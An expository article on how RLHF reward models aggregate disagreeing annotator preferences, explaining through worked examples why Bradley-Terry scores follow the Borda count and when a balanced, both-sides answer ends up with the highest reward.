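Replacing the reward model with a language model that reads both answers doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a widely used chatbot benchmark, on the same kinds of pairs. Although the judge could declare a tie, it named a winner in 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref cases and 73.1% of the agreed ones, but in only 42.6% of those that most annotators had called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of diverging cases, 64.6% of agreed ones and 65.0% of sharply divided ones.

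The judge also consistently favored some kinds of answer over others. Where annotators disagreed about whether the assistant should have complied with a request, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both answers were refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons, while flat statements that the assistant could not comply won 22%.

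A result from Zhang and colleagues comes closer to hedging. They took underspecified requests and separated the answers that covered several possible readings from those that asked the user to clarify. A judge scoring each answer out of 10 gave the first group 8.48 on average and the second 6.94. The judge may have been rewarding answers for covering all the possibilities, and training an assistant on such scores would encourage it to do the same. Or the clarifying questions may have scored lower because they leave the user without an answer for the time being. The comparison also leaves out answers that committed to one reading. And the readings were guesses at what the user meant, whereas an answer about abortion has to deal with positions that people actually hold.

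The judges in these tests only had to compare or score answers. A fairer test might be to ask a language model directly how people would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, with models of up to 671 billion parameters and five datasets, including HelpSteer2 and collections of posts labelled for hate speech and emotion. They compared conventional models with DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason at length by solving problems with checkable answers.

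On items where people were most divided, the reasoning models came closer to the real split than their conventional counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Yet asking a conventional model to think step by step improved its estimates in 70% of cases. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one right answer leaves models poorly suited to questions with several. If they are right, generative reward models may have the same weakness, since they also reason before they score. However, the models in this study date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

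### Preferences that don't outlast the question

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many of the choices annotators make are preferences. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked about the same political issue at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no settled opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Psychologists later showed that people also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

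To look for this in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. They found 683 pairs of ratings, and in about 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these cases the two exchanges were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average.

They classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real preference to report. For example, one person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% were preferences constructed on the spot, like the two ratings of the reply about Kanye West. Most of the rest looked like careless mistakes. The researchers attributed only one case to a genuine but unsettled view. In that case, an annotator gave 63 and then 85 to a chatbot for agreeing that nobody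 who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

These percentages describe 44 cases that the researchers picked for their inconsistency, so we can't conclude that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification is also somewhat circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether people could have a view about the content. They then report that greetings produced non-attitudes and that value-laden content mostly produced constructed preferences.

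The Kanye example still poses a problem for the averaging hypothesis, because the unstable rating is of a neutral answer to a contested question. The usual explanation is that pooling merges the ratings of annotators who want one side with those of annotators who want the other. But if the same reader can find a neutral answer balanced one day and evasive the next, a reward model's training data can be evenly split over hedged answers even when annotators don't form opposing groups.

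Unstable choices can still carry information. Someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and training on it is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences but reject extending it to non-attitudes, or to choices that change with the wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words.

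Such inconsistency doesn't necessarily cancel out in a large sample, either. The more consistent PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent ones. Dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

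People seem to repeat their strong preferences more consistently than their slight ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days. Their "much better" choices were more consistent than their "slightly better" ones, which the researchers left out of their tests because they were too inconsistent. This lends some support to Zhang and colleagues' definition of diverging preferences, which excludes clashes between two slight preferences.

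A repeat test can't detect when annotators interpret the instructions differently. Annotators often have to choose the more "helpful" answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take that to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer the same way every time, so they would appear to have different values when they had really understood the instructions differently. Clearer instructions might remove much of the disagreement.

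### Several acceptable answers and one winner

Even annotators with firm and sincere preferences may disagree less than their choices suggest, because choosing A over B doesn't mean that B is bad. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. People can prefer one date and still accept the other.

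Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge AI-written answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three judges. Judges marked each answer as acceptable or not, rather than choosing a favourite. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had approval from two or more judges. In 70.1% of the 321 individual judgements, the participant accepted more than one answer.

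Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they saw, or about 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. So the 79% shows that participants accepted answers readily, but it can't show by itself that different answers appealed to distinct cultural outlooks. Chua and colleagues rely on the participants' written reasons to argue that.

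Their criticism of forced choice is valid even without the percentage. If annotators have to pick one answer, the data will always contain a winner, even when everyone would have been content with any of the answers. Some of the disagreement in datasets like MultiPref may come from people choosing opposite answers when they would have accepted either. MultiPref at least lets annotators mark ties and rate how strong their preference is, which many datasets don't.

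A Bradley-Terry reward model gives the runner-up a score, perhaps only slightly below the winner's, although Chua and colleagues describe the runner-up as lost. It is lost later, if reinforcement learning leads to preference collapse.

In two of the examples that Chua and colleagues print, the balanced answer, which weighs competing considerations, would disappear. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and the other was about using Malay in a private company. Both times, practical advice won over all three judges, while the balanced answer won over two. The paper prints only four such examples, and one more vote for the balanced answer would have produced a tie.

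## Hidden context and the Borda count

Annotators' tastes, values, moods and readings of the instructions affect which answer they pick, but a reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the choice without being an input to the reward model. They prove that a single score trained on such choices ranks answers by their Borda count.

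Hidden context includes more than the annotator's identity. Annotators compared answers for helpfulness in one part of Anthropic's HH dataset and for harmlessness in another, so a reward model trained on both parts doesn't receive the criterion behind each label. Hidden context can also be a fact available to the annotator but not to the model, such as the date, or a momentary error, which the theory represents as a random amount added to how good an answer seems. The same formulas cover conflicts of values and careless clicks, so the theory applies regardless of why annotators disagree, but a developer can't use it to determine which of the two caused a disagreement.

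### From utilities to win rates

Let u(a, z) be the utility of answer a for a person in context z. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else.

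Here z is the family's income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when an answer uses space to mention the grant, 20% gain 10, and an answer that doesn't mention it is worth 0 to everyone. The average utility of mentioning the grant is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

The reward model never sees these utilities. In the theory, each person picks the answer with the higher utility, and a tie counts as half a win for each answer. The pooled chance that a beats b is therefore

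p(a, b) = share of contexts where u(a, z) > u(b, z) + ½ × share where the two are equal

The answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it 1.39 below the other answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant mention the grant less often. Mentioning it is better on average, because poorer students need the advice and wealthier students only have a little more to read.

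### Why the score follows the Borda count

With two answers, the score follows the vote, but with three, the top score can go to an answer that loses a vote against one of the others, like the both-sides answer in the voting-age example. The following example is a concrete version of an abstract one in a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Suppose students ask the chatbot how to spend the summer, and it can recommend a research programme, a paid job or rest. The table gives the utility of each recommendation for three groups of students.

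| Share of students | Programme | Job | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The programme beats the job by 60% to 40% and beats rest by the same margin. The job beats rest by 90% to 10%.

An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against all n answers in the set, where its comparison with itself counts as one half:

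BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a, b)

This gives (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.57, for the programme, 0.60 for the job and 0.33 for rest. By Theorem 3.1, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in order of these scores, so the job gets the highest reward. Yet a majority of students prefer the programme to each of the others, and its average utility is more than twice the job's. The job comes first because 40% of students rank the programme last and none rank the job last.

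The proof starts from the way training finds the scores. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to every score is zero, and for each answer a that condition works out as

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The left side adds up the win rates the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the win rates from the annotators' choices. Training therefore makes each answer's predicted total match its actual total, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

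If we replace r(a) on the left with a variable t, the sum becomes Σ_b σ(t − r(b)), which is the same function for every answer and rises as t rises. So an answer with a higher total has a higher score, and dividing the total by n gives the Borda count. A mild penalty on large scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues add to keep the scores finite, doesn't change the ranking.

Individual pairs can be some way off. These are the win rates in the summer example and the ones that the best-fitting scores predict:

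| Pair | Students' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Programme over job | 60% | 46% |
| Programme over rest | 60% | 74% |
| Job over rest | 90% | 76% |

The model misses every pair by about 14 points and names the wrong winner in the first, but each answer's total is correct.

Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of totals to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on how to calculate tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the application to hidden context in RLHF.

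### When the ranking matches average utility

Borda count and average utility often rank answers the same way. Write ū(a) for the average utility of an answer and ε(a) = u(a, z) − ū(a) for the part that varies with the context z. Theorem 3.2 shows that the two rankings match if these deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. The distribution must also meet a further condition, which excludes some unusual distributions but not normal or uniform ones. An answer with a higher average utility then has a better chance of being preferred to any given alternative, so its Borda count is also higher.

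Random slips of judgement could plausibly meet these conditions, but opinions on contested questions are unlikely to. People who like an argument for lowering the voting age tend to dislike the argument against it, so the deviations aren't independent. In the grant example, the deviations also have different distributions, because students differ over the answer that mentions the grant but are all indifferent to the one that leaves it out. The rankings may still match in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

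### What comparisons can't recover

A better training method wouldn't solve the problem, because the comparisons don't contain the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.4 with two answers and two equally common contexts. Answer a is always worth 0. If b is worth 3 in one context and −1 in the other, b is better by 1 on average. If b is worth 1 and −3 instead, it is worse by 1 on average. Either way, each answer wins half the comparisons. A method that always turns the same data into the same scores will rank a and b the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

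Asking annotators for ratings would help in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression, a standard method for predicting a number, recovers average utility if annotators report their utilities. But annotators would have to use a common scale, and one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Halpern and colleagues point to the time an annotator takes to decide as another source of information about preference strength.

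Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang bound how much average utility a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a person chooses a over b with probability σ(η · (u(a) − u(b))), so a larger η means that people choose the answer they prefer more reliably. They measure loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, Bradley-Terry training always gives the Borda winner, and for large η its worst-case ratio is at least about η and at most a constant multiple of η². If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

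More reliable annotators make the worst case worse because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Suppose that someone with a slight preference for a picks it 52% of the time, and someone with a strong preference picks it 70% of the time. The win rates then carry some information about strength, which is lost if both people always pick a.

One alternative, the maximal lottery, does reach the limit of η/2. It picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other mix of answers would beat it on average. In the summer example it would always recommend the programme, since the programme wins a majority against each of the other two answers.

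### Ranks instead of amounts

Proposition 3.5 expresses the Borda count in a form that is easy to compare with average utility. For a person in context z, let F_z(x) be the fraction of answers with utility below x, counting ties as half. Then

BC(a) = average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

Average utility is the same expression without F_z. The Borda count therefore replaces each person's utility for an answer with its percentile among the available answers and then averages the percentiles.

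Suppose one person's utilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Improving an answer from 0 to 1 moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th, while improving it from 2 to 3 moves it from the 98th to just above the 99th. Both improvements are worth the same to the person, but the second hardly affects the score. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) similarly concludes that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

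Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. They numbered the alternatives from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, each alternative's utility equalled its number. Above 0.8, a coin toss set the utility to either twice the number or zero, so the average utility still equalled the number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count instead of average utility. By Borda count, the alternative numbered 1, which has the highest average utility, ranks level with the one numbered 0.45.

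Underweighting strong preferences hurts the students who need to hear about the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Percentiles prevent people from gaining influence by having, or claiming to have, stronger preferences than everyone else.

### The incentive to misreport

Annotators can still gain influence by lying about their order of preference, a point Siththaranjan and colleagues take from the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on the Borda count. In the summer example, the job leads because it beats rest by 90% to 10%. Suppose some supporters of the programme pretend to prefer rest to the job. Each false vote lowers the job's total and leaves the programme's unchanged. Once slightly more than 10% of all students do this, or about one in six of the programme's supporters, the programme takes first place.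 They don't risk making rest the winner, since it would finish behind the programme even if all the programme's supporters joined in.

Paid annotators judge few comparisons and rarely know how others voted, so most have little opportunity or reason to do this. An organised group rating a public chatbot's answers would be better placed. Its natural target would be an answer that most people find acceptable, so campaigners on either side of a contested question have a reason to mark down an answer that presents both.

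### How the ballot changes the ranking

Theorem 3.1 assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

The rule is still a Borda count when some answers appear more often than others, but their frequencies can change which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the theorem in which the answers can come from any distribution, as long as both answers in a pair are drawn from it independently. An answer's Borda count is then its chance of beating a random candidate from that distribution, so common candidates count for more. In the summer example, the programme's lead over the job is 0.1 − 0.4w, where w is the share of candidates that recommend rest. If a third of the candidates recommend each option, the job wins. With the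 same student preferences, the programme wins if less than a quarter of the candidates recommend rest.

Reworded copies of an answer can have the same effect. If the candidates include three versions of the programme answer and one of each other answer, the share for rest falls to a fifth and the programme comes first. Halpern and colleagues think this problem is especially natural for language models, which often express the same few answers in many ways. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose giving less weight to answers with many near neighbours, though this requires choosing how to measure nearness.

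Candidate answers often come from the starting model, so an answer's score depends on how well it does against the answers that model usually writes. If the starting model mostly writes hedged answers, a one-sided answer has to beat them to score well.

The ranking can also change if students never compare some of the pairs. If they compare the programme with the job and the job with rest, but never the programme with rest, a Bradley-Terry model can match both win rates exactly, and it ranks the programme first.

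*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes what Bradley-Terry training does in general. The training finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. If some set of scores fits every win rate exactly, the weights make no difference. In the full summer example, no scores do. Based on the other two win rates, a Bradley-Terry model would predict that the programme beats rest about 93% of the time, but its actual win rate is only 60%. How often each pair is compared therefore affects which errors the model makes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the term "ballot design" for the choice of candidates, the annotators' instructions and the comparison procedure.

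Limited data causes a different problem. Many prompts have only two answers and one label, so developers can't observe a win rate, let alone a Borda count. Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data needed depends on how decisively answers beat one another and how well the comparisons connect them. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, the groups can't be ranked against each other from the comparisons alone. The reward model has to fill such gaps by generalising from other answers and prompts.

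The model uses the same parameters to score every response, so the parameters that best fit most of the comparisons may misrank a pair on which everyone agrees. Ge and co-authors proved this for scores that are a linear function of fixed features, and Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the theorem to richer functions.

Reward models also depart from the ideal in experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained models on every label, and these were about as confident on pairs that annotators disagreed on as on pairs they agreed on. Unrestricted scores would have been closer together on the pairs with disagreement. The theorem is therefore a better guide to what the training objective favours than to how a particular reward model will rank two answers.

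### What pairwise choices hide about annotators

Developers who know that annotators disagree might want to identify the different types of annotators. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that a single choice between two answers per person can't reveal these types, however many people take part. In their model, each answer has known features, such as relevance and style, and each person gives every feature a weight. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite. If people in one half choose a over b with probability q, those in the other half do so with probability 1 − q. Every pair of answers then splits 50/50 across the population, whether people's preferences are strong or weak.

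A choice among three answers can distinguish these populations. Suppose the answers have values of −1, 0 and 1 on some feature. If nobody cares about the feature, each answer gets a third of the first choices. If half the people give it a weight of 3 and half a weight of −3, each of the outer answers gets about 48% and the middle one about 5%. In pairwise comparisons, the middle answer wins half the time in both populations. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, asking each person once for their favourite of three answers is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people and enough variety in the answers.

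Siththaranjan and colleagues give a simpler example of what pairwise comparisons leave out. Two people rank three answers. If their rankings are *b* > *a* > *c* and *c* > *a* > *b*, both put *a* in the middle. If the rankings are *a* > *b* > *c* and *c* > *b* > *a*, then *a* is one person's favourite and the other's last choice. Every pair splits evenly in both cases, so a reward model gives all three answers the same score, and its developer can't tell whether *a* is a compromise or divides the two people. This also limits which voting rules the developer could use instead, because pairwise win rates are enough to calculate a Borda or Copeland ranking but not to count first choices.

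Even the amount of disagreement is hard to recover. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the usual estimators, which minimise an average loss, cannot reliably measure how much people differ in their preference between two answers without information about who made each choice. This is a problem for methods such as DPL that predict a distribution of scores from anonymous comparisons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shares Chua and colleagues' concern that some of the apparent disagreement comes from forced choice.

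A reward model's score is better understood as the result of a vote than as an average opinion, since a different set of candidates can reverse the ranking without anyone changing their opinion. A both-sides answer can win that vote without being anyone's favourite or representing the average view, but it has to beat the other candidates often enough.

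## When a both-sides answer earns the highest reward

Three answers to the voting-age question are enough to work out how often a both-sides answer has to win to earn the highest reward. A argues for lowering the age to 16, B argues against it, and H sets out both positions and endorses neither. A reward model that can give each answer any score, trained on every label, ranks them by Borda count, so the averaging hypothesis holds only if H has the highest count. Here, we define an answer's count as the average of its win rates against the other two, since leaving out its comparison with itself doesn't change the ranking.

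### Two camps with firm rankings

Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, H, B and the other 40% rank them B, H, A. Everyone always picks the answer they rank higher. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers, and H wins 40% against A and 60% against B. Averaging each answer's win rates gives Borda counts of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for H and 0.4 for B.

So the majority's side gets the highest score, even though H is nobody's last choice. H beats A only among B's supporters and beats B only among A's supporters. Those two groups add up to everyone, so H's count is always 0.5, whatever the size of the camps. The larger camp's answer has a count equal to that camp's share, so the best H can do is a three-way tie when the camps are equal. Making H a more attractive second choice wouldn't help, because the votes don't record how close a second it is.

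This is probably what most people picture when they imagine a divided public, and here pooling produces a partisan answer.

### Some annotators prefer balance

Now suppose that 50% rank the answers A, H, B, 30% rank them B, H, A, and the remaining 20% put H first and split evenly between A and B for second place. H ties with A and beats B by 70 to 30, so its count is 0.60. A beats B by 60 to 40, and their counts are 0.55 and 0.35.

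H wins, although only a fifth of annotators like it best, because the others disagree with one another. If the other 80% had all put A first, A would have won by 0.85 to 0.60. The averaging hypothesis is most convincing in a case like this, where a modest preference for balance decides the outcome because everyone else is split.

If the other annotators favour A by 60 to 40, about 12% of all annotators must put H first for it to earn the highest reward. If the others favour A by 90 to 10, the share rises to about 35%.

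H's lead also depends on which candidate answers are compared. In the 50/30/20 example, H only ties with A, and it leads overall only because it beats B by a wider margin than A does. If the model that supplies the candidates rarely produces answers against the change, H's lead shrinks to almost nothing.

### Choices that depend on strength of feeling

Real annotators don't always pick the answer they prefer, and their choices are least predictable when they like two answers almost equally. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this with a logistic choice rule, in which a higher consistency factor η means people more reliably choose the answer they prefer.

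Say that an answer taking a person's own side is worth 0.75 to them, H is worth 0.68, and an answer taking the other side is worth 0.48. These values are close to average approval ratings in the survey for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. The consistency factor is an assumption. Participants rated one answer per issue and never chose between two, so the survey doesn't show how reliably they would have chosen. With η at 10 and a 60/40 split in favour of A, the win rates are:

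| Comparison | A's supporters | B's supporters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over H | 67% | 12% | 45% |
| A over B | 94% | 6% | 59% |
| H over B | 88% | 33% | 66% |

H now has the highest count, at about 0.61, against 0.52 for A and 0.38 for B. Both camps still prefer their own side to H, as they did when their rankings were firm. But now A's supporters choose A over H only 67% of the time, while B's supporters choose H over A 88% of the time, so H wins by more among B's supporters than it loses by among A's.

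Gölz and colleagues use the term "mythical" user for the person whose utilities best explain the pooled choices. In this example, the mythical user likes H best, but neither camp does.

If annotators choose more consistently, A overtakes H once η reaches about 27. At that point, annotators choose their own side over H about 87% of the time. As η rises further, the counts approach those of the firm camps, which are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for H and 0.4 for B. For very small η, the ranking follows average utility, which is 0.68 for H, 0.64 for A and 0.59 for B. H is therefore the best answer on average in this example, but a reward model trained on highly consistent annotators would rank A above it.

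A developer could measure whether 67% or 87% is closer to the truth by asking people to choose between an answer on their side and a balanced one. The result could be 67% without anyone wavering, if two-thirds of A's supporters always chose A over H and the other third always chose H because they prefer balance. A factor of 10 may therefore reasonably describe a camp whose members differ, even if each of them is quite sure.

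The size of the majority also matters. With η at 10 and the same utilities, H has the highest count only while the larger camp stays below about 72%, and above that A does. If pooled disagreement causes hedging in this way, we would expect assistants to hedge on questions that divide annotators evenly and take sides on questions where annotators lean heavily one way, regardless of how the public divides.

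Averages over many issues can also mislead. In the survey, conservatives' approval of the balanced answers on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of answers on their own side, a much bigger drop than the average. If the 40% who favour B value H at only 0.5 and everything else stays the same, A beats H by about 0.58 to 0.49. One camp's strong dislike of balance can therefore give the other camp's answer the highest score.

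### Both camps like the both-sides answer least

Some people find an even-handed answer evasive and may prefer an opponent's argument to no argument. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, H and 40% rank them B, A, H. H loses every comparison and has a Borda count of 0, compared with 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B.

Even if annotators choose inconsistently, H can't earn the highest reward when everyone values it less than either alternative. It wins less than half of its comparisons with each, and the three answers' win rates always average 0.5, so one of the others must have a higher rate. The exception is when a reward model's scores can't vary freely. Halpern and colleagues describe how such models can fail to generalise, which can happen even when annotators all agree.

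This rules out a popular account of what pooling does. ElFadeel (2024) gives a typical version in an online essay on RLHF. In his example, half the annotators want detailed, technical answers and half want concise, accessible ones, so the reward model produces medium-length, moderately technical answers "that neither group actually wants".

If both groups preferred both alternatives to the medium answer, it would lose every comparison and get the lowest score. It can win only if each group prefers it to the other group's favourite. Even then, it only ties if the groups are equal in size and annotators always choose according to their rankings. It comes out ahead if some annotators like it best, or if people choose less reliably between close alternatives than between distant ones. Pooling can therefore select an answer that is nobody's favourite, but not one that everybody likes least, provided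 the scores can be adjusted freely.

ElFadeel writes that Bradley-Terry training converges to something like the mean of the subpopulations, but his formula averages choice probabilities, not the content of the answers. He also warns that a reward model will largely ignore a 20% minority. That outcome, rather than a compromise, is to be expected when the camps hold firm preferences and differ in size.

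### When opposed tastes cancel

A both-sides answer can also earn the highest reward for reasons unrelated to its being a compromise. Suppose an annotator's utility for an answer depends on the answer's stance and thoroughness. Answer A has a stance of +1, B has −1 and H has 0. Half of the annotators add the stance to their utility, the other half subtract it, and all of them choose by the logistic rule with η = 1.

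If the answers are equally thorough, annotators split 50/50 on every pair. Their opposing preferences cancel out, so the reward stays the same as an answer moves from "for" to "against." This alone gives H no advantage, because it ties with the other two answers.

Now let H be more thorough than A and B, and let everyone value that by 0.5. H's win rate against A is the average over the two halves:

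½ · σ(−1 + 0.5) + ½ · σ(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.60

The hedged answer, H, also wins 60% of its comparisons with B, so its average win rate is 0.60, while each of the others averages 0.45. People disagree strongly about the voting age, but the reward model has learned to score thorough answers higher.

The uncontested feature could just as easily be politeness, length or tidy formatting, or even balance itself if people on both sides appreciate it. When participants in the balanced-approval survey rated an answer highly, they praised balanced answers more often than the models' default answers for even presentation and a respectful tone, but less often for clarity and conciseness. A both-sides answer therefore has some features that most people like and lacks others, and its advantage on a flat question depends on which matter more. A one-sided answer that is courteous and well organised could get most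 of the same credit.

When annotators feel more strongly about the stance, uncontested features such as thoroughness matter less in their direct choices. If they weight the stance by 3 instead of 1, H wins only 52% of its comparisons, but the reward model still gives it the highest score.

When annotators disagree about a political stance, their preferences cancel out and the stance stops affecting the reward. This partly fits the averaging hypothesis, but tastes that annotators share then determine which answer earns the highest reward. If the reward model learned those tastes from other subjects, removing political comparisons from the data would change very little.

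### From the highest score to the usual answer

A slightly higher score can lead the assistant to give one answer much more often than the others. The size of this effect depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The next table applies the formula for the optimal assistant to a starting model that gives A, H and B each a third of the time.

| Annotators | H at β = 1 | H at β = 0.1 | One-sided answers at β = 0.1 |
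|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps, 60/40 | 33% | 6% | A 93%, B under 1% |
| 20% put H first | 42% | 80% | A 20%, B under 1% |
| Strength of feeling, η = 10 | 43% | 92% | A 8%, B under 1% |
| Both camps put H last | 0% | 0% | A 98%, B 2% |
| Opposed tastes cancel, H more thorough | 43% | 96% | A and B 2% each |

With firm camps and a weak penalty, the assistant answers A 93% of the time, though only 60% of annotators support A. This preference collapse reduces hedging here, but it increases hedging when H has the highest score. In the example where 20% of annotators put H first, H scores only 0.14 higher than A, yet the assistant hedges 80% of the time. So an assistant's hedging nearly all the time is not evidence that people nearly always want it to.

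Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the penalty doesn't solve preference collapse, because it ties the assistant to a starting model with preferences of its own. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise that probability, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

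This matters for both firm camps and strong compromises. In the firm-camps example, A has the highest score. If the starting model hedges 80% of the time and gives A and B 10% each, the trained assistant still hedges 79% of the time with β at 1, but only about 35% with β at 0.1. A user of the assistant trained with β at 1 would mostly see hedged answers, even though the reward weakly discouraged hedging.

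The reverse can happen when H has the highest score but is rare to begin with. In the strength-of-feeling example, suppose the starting model hedges 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. At β = 0.1, the trained assistant hedges in 18% of its answers and argues for A in 80%. In practice, hedging can be even rarer than the formula predicts, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the assistant produces during training. If both-sides answers turn up once in ten thousand attempts, training may never include one.

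Xiao and colleagues looked for lopsided starting models using two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities. The starting model often assigned one answer an almost infinitely higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much milder. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

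That doesn't necessarily count against both-sides answers, which tend to be long, because there are vastly more ways to write a long answer than a short one. How often the model hedges depends on the combined probability of every both-sides text it might write, and comparing two individual texts doesn't measure that.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, which makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, regardless of the starting model. To keep the text natural, the practical version applies this only to answers that are likely enough under the starting model. It reduced a measure of the mismatch between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match, from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

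However, an assistant that matches the reward model can still differ from people's first choices. With this remedy, the assistant would hedge 42% of the time in the example where 20% of annotators put H first, because H's score also reflects its second places. The remedy stops a small lead in score from making one answer nearly universal, but the scores still follow the Borda count.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) change the selection step instead. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, they study a model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own selected outputs. If developers always select with the same reward, the outputs concentrate on whatever that reward ranks highest. If they choose one of two rewards at random for each selection, the model can settle into a stable mix of the answers each reward favours. When the rewards are far enough apart, the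 proportions in that mix are close to how often developers use each reward.

In the strength-of-feeling example, the hedging depends largely on pooling the rewards before selection. If each camp instead has its own reward, equal to 10 times its utilities, and training uses the reward from A's supporters 60% of the time, the model ends up arguing for A about 61% of the time and for B about 39%, and H disappears. These figures come from the update rule that Falahati and colleagues derive for large batches of candidates. A single pooled reward from the same people would leave only H. The result depends on the multiplier, and below about 8.5 some hedged answers remain even when the rewards alternate. The theory also assumes that each retraining step fits the selected outputs exactly.

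In this step, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as the order of the scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the assistant must stay within a set distance of its starting model, RLHF's worst-case loss in average utility can grow exponentially with η. If developers don't choose the two answers in each pair independently, the loss can have no limit. These worst cases are little guide to a typical question about the voting age, but they show that a ranking can look reasonable without guaranteeing that the assistant will behave reasonably.

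### Conditions for a hedged optimum

Three win rates decide whether H has a higher Borda count than A. Writing p(H, A) for the share of comparisons in which annotators choose H over A, the condition is

2 · p(H, A) + p(H, B) > 1 + p(A, B)

and H needs the matching inequality to hold for B. With firm camps at 60/40 the left side is 1.4 and the right side 1.6, so A wins. In the strength-of-feeling example, the figures are about 1.76 and 1.59. Anyone with enough comparisons of all three kinds of answer can check this directly, without knowing annotators' utilities or how consistent they are.

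As everybody's second choice, H has a win rate of only 0.5, so something else must raise it above that. Some annotators may like H best, both camps may value some of its qualities, or people may choose less reliably between their own side and a balanced answer than between a balanced answer and the other side. None of these is enough if one camp is much larger than the other, or if either camp dislikes balance strongly enough. The result also depends on which answers are compared. An answer that argues for one side while treating the other fairly might beat all three, and training would then produce opinions with caveats.

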